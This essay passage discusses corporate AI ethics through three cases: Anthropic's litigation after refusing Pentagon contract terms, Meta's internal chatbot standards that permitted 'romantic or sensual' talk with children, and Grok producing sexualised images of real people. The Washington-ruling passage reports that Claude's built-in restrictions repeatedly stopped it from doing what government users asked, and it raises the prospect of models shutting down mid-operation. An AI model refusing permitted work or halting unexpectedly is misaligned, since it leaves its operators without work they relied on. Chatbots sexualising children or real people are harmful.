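After Anthropic refused, the government took measures that the company estimated would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. A company that accepts such a loss probably means what it says, though a public stand can also attract customers and staff, and Anthropic may not have expected the government to go so far.

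### The two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because disputes under the two statutes go to different courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it is aimed at covert acts, and an open disagreement about a contract is not covert.

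The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. This statute covers what "any person" may do and does not mention an adversary. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Katsas also raised the prospect that AI models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

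The judges also read some of the same events differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that the company took no action to stop it and that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that he had no objection. The majority in Washington thought the dispute had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

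| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did the company get fair notice and a chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Is it wrong to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons? | Not decided | Not decided |

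The different statutes explain the first row of answers better than the others, on which the two courts plainly disagreed.

Neither court had to decide whether the two uses are wrong. Lin held that the First Amendment protected Anthropic when it explained its "practical and moral reasons", but the amendment protects bad reasons as well as good ones. She also wrote that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He was describing who makes the decision, not whether they made it well. The court did receive a brief supporting Anthropic from a group of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026).

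Anthropic therefore can't cite the August ruling as proof that its two exceptions were morally right, and the Department can't cite the September ruling as proof that the uses are acceptable.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin is on hold until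 the Washington court finishes.

Refusing a contract term is still lawful, but since the September ruling, a supplier that refuses one the Department considers essential may also lose its work as a subcontractor. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, also warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Directors should consider that risk when they compare their options.

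### Reasons written before the decision

Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, but the four-page memo justifying it is dated 2 March. Lin took this as a sign that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision already made. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with his memo calling the company an unacceptable threat.

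Amodei had explained his objections to Michael in emails from December onwards, before newspapers reported the dispute, and he signed the public refusal himself. The emails show who at Anthropic is responsible for the decision and that the company held its reasons before it could gain anything from publicity, though they don't show that Amodei was right.

Any company can keep a similar record. Before making a decision, it could write a page listing the person deciding, the people who would be harmed, the best argument against the decision, and anyone who disagreed. If the haulage company buys the mood software and a driver later complains, the directors can check what they knew instead of asking the lawyers for a justification.

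### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Approval by the right people is a poor substitute for reasons to think a use of AI is right. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. The document allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and tell a child how attractive they were, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

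Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with Meta's policies. That is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them, unless none of the approvers had read those pages closely.

American law at the time barely addressed what a chatbot may tell a child, and legislators had hardly considered the question. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to take steps against sexually explicit material for users they know to be minors, but it would not clearly cover a romantic conversation. A lawyer could therefore have approved much of the document in good faith. No one in the process had the main job of speaking for the children who would be harmed.

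Nobody needs ethical theory to test the moral reason here. If an adult employee had held the same conversation with a customer's ten-year-old, Meta would presumably have dismissed the employee. Anyone who approved the rule needed to explain why a chatbot should have more freedom than an employee, and a signature is not an explanation. The ethicist may have objected and been overruled, or may have seen only a summary. A director who wants to know what happened should ask for the ethicist's written advice.

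The standards also included a warning that the answers they allowed were not necessarily ideal, which is a common defence of minimum rules. But the people who train and check a chatbot have to mark answers as acceptable or not, so whatever the standards allow will tend to pass.

### Grok and local law

In January 2026 several countries were investigating Elon Musk's company xAI because users of its social network, X, were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on the network would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user worldwide. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Musk wrote that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws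 of each country or state.

The limit on editing is an ethical decision like the one Anthropic made, because it applies whether or not a law requires it. The limit on generating images follows only the law. There is a reasonable argument for that, because countries disagree about swimwear, and a company that applied the strictest country's rules to everybody would impose one society's idea of modesty on all the others.

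But the women who complained objected because they had not agreed to the pictures. A rule based on consent would apply the same way in Texas and in Malaysia, since whether someone agreed doesn't depend on the country. It would let a swimwear company make pictures of a model it had hired, and stop a man from making them of a colleague who had not agreed.

The laws that X's limit depends on are also incomplete. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it mostly concerns nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not usually cover a bikini picture.

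A block by location also makes people's protection depend on where the user is. A stranger in a country that doesn't ban such images can still make one of a woman in a country that does, and somebody can then send it to her colleagues.
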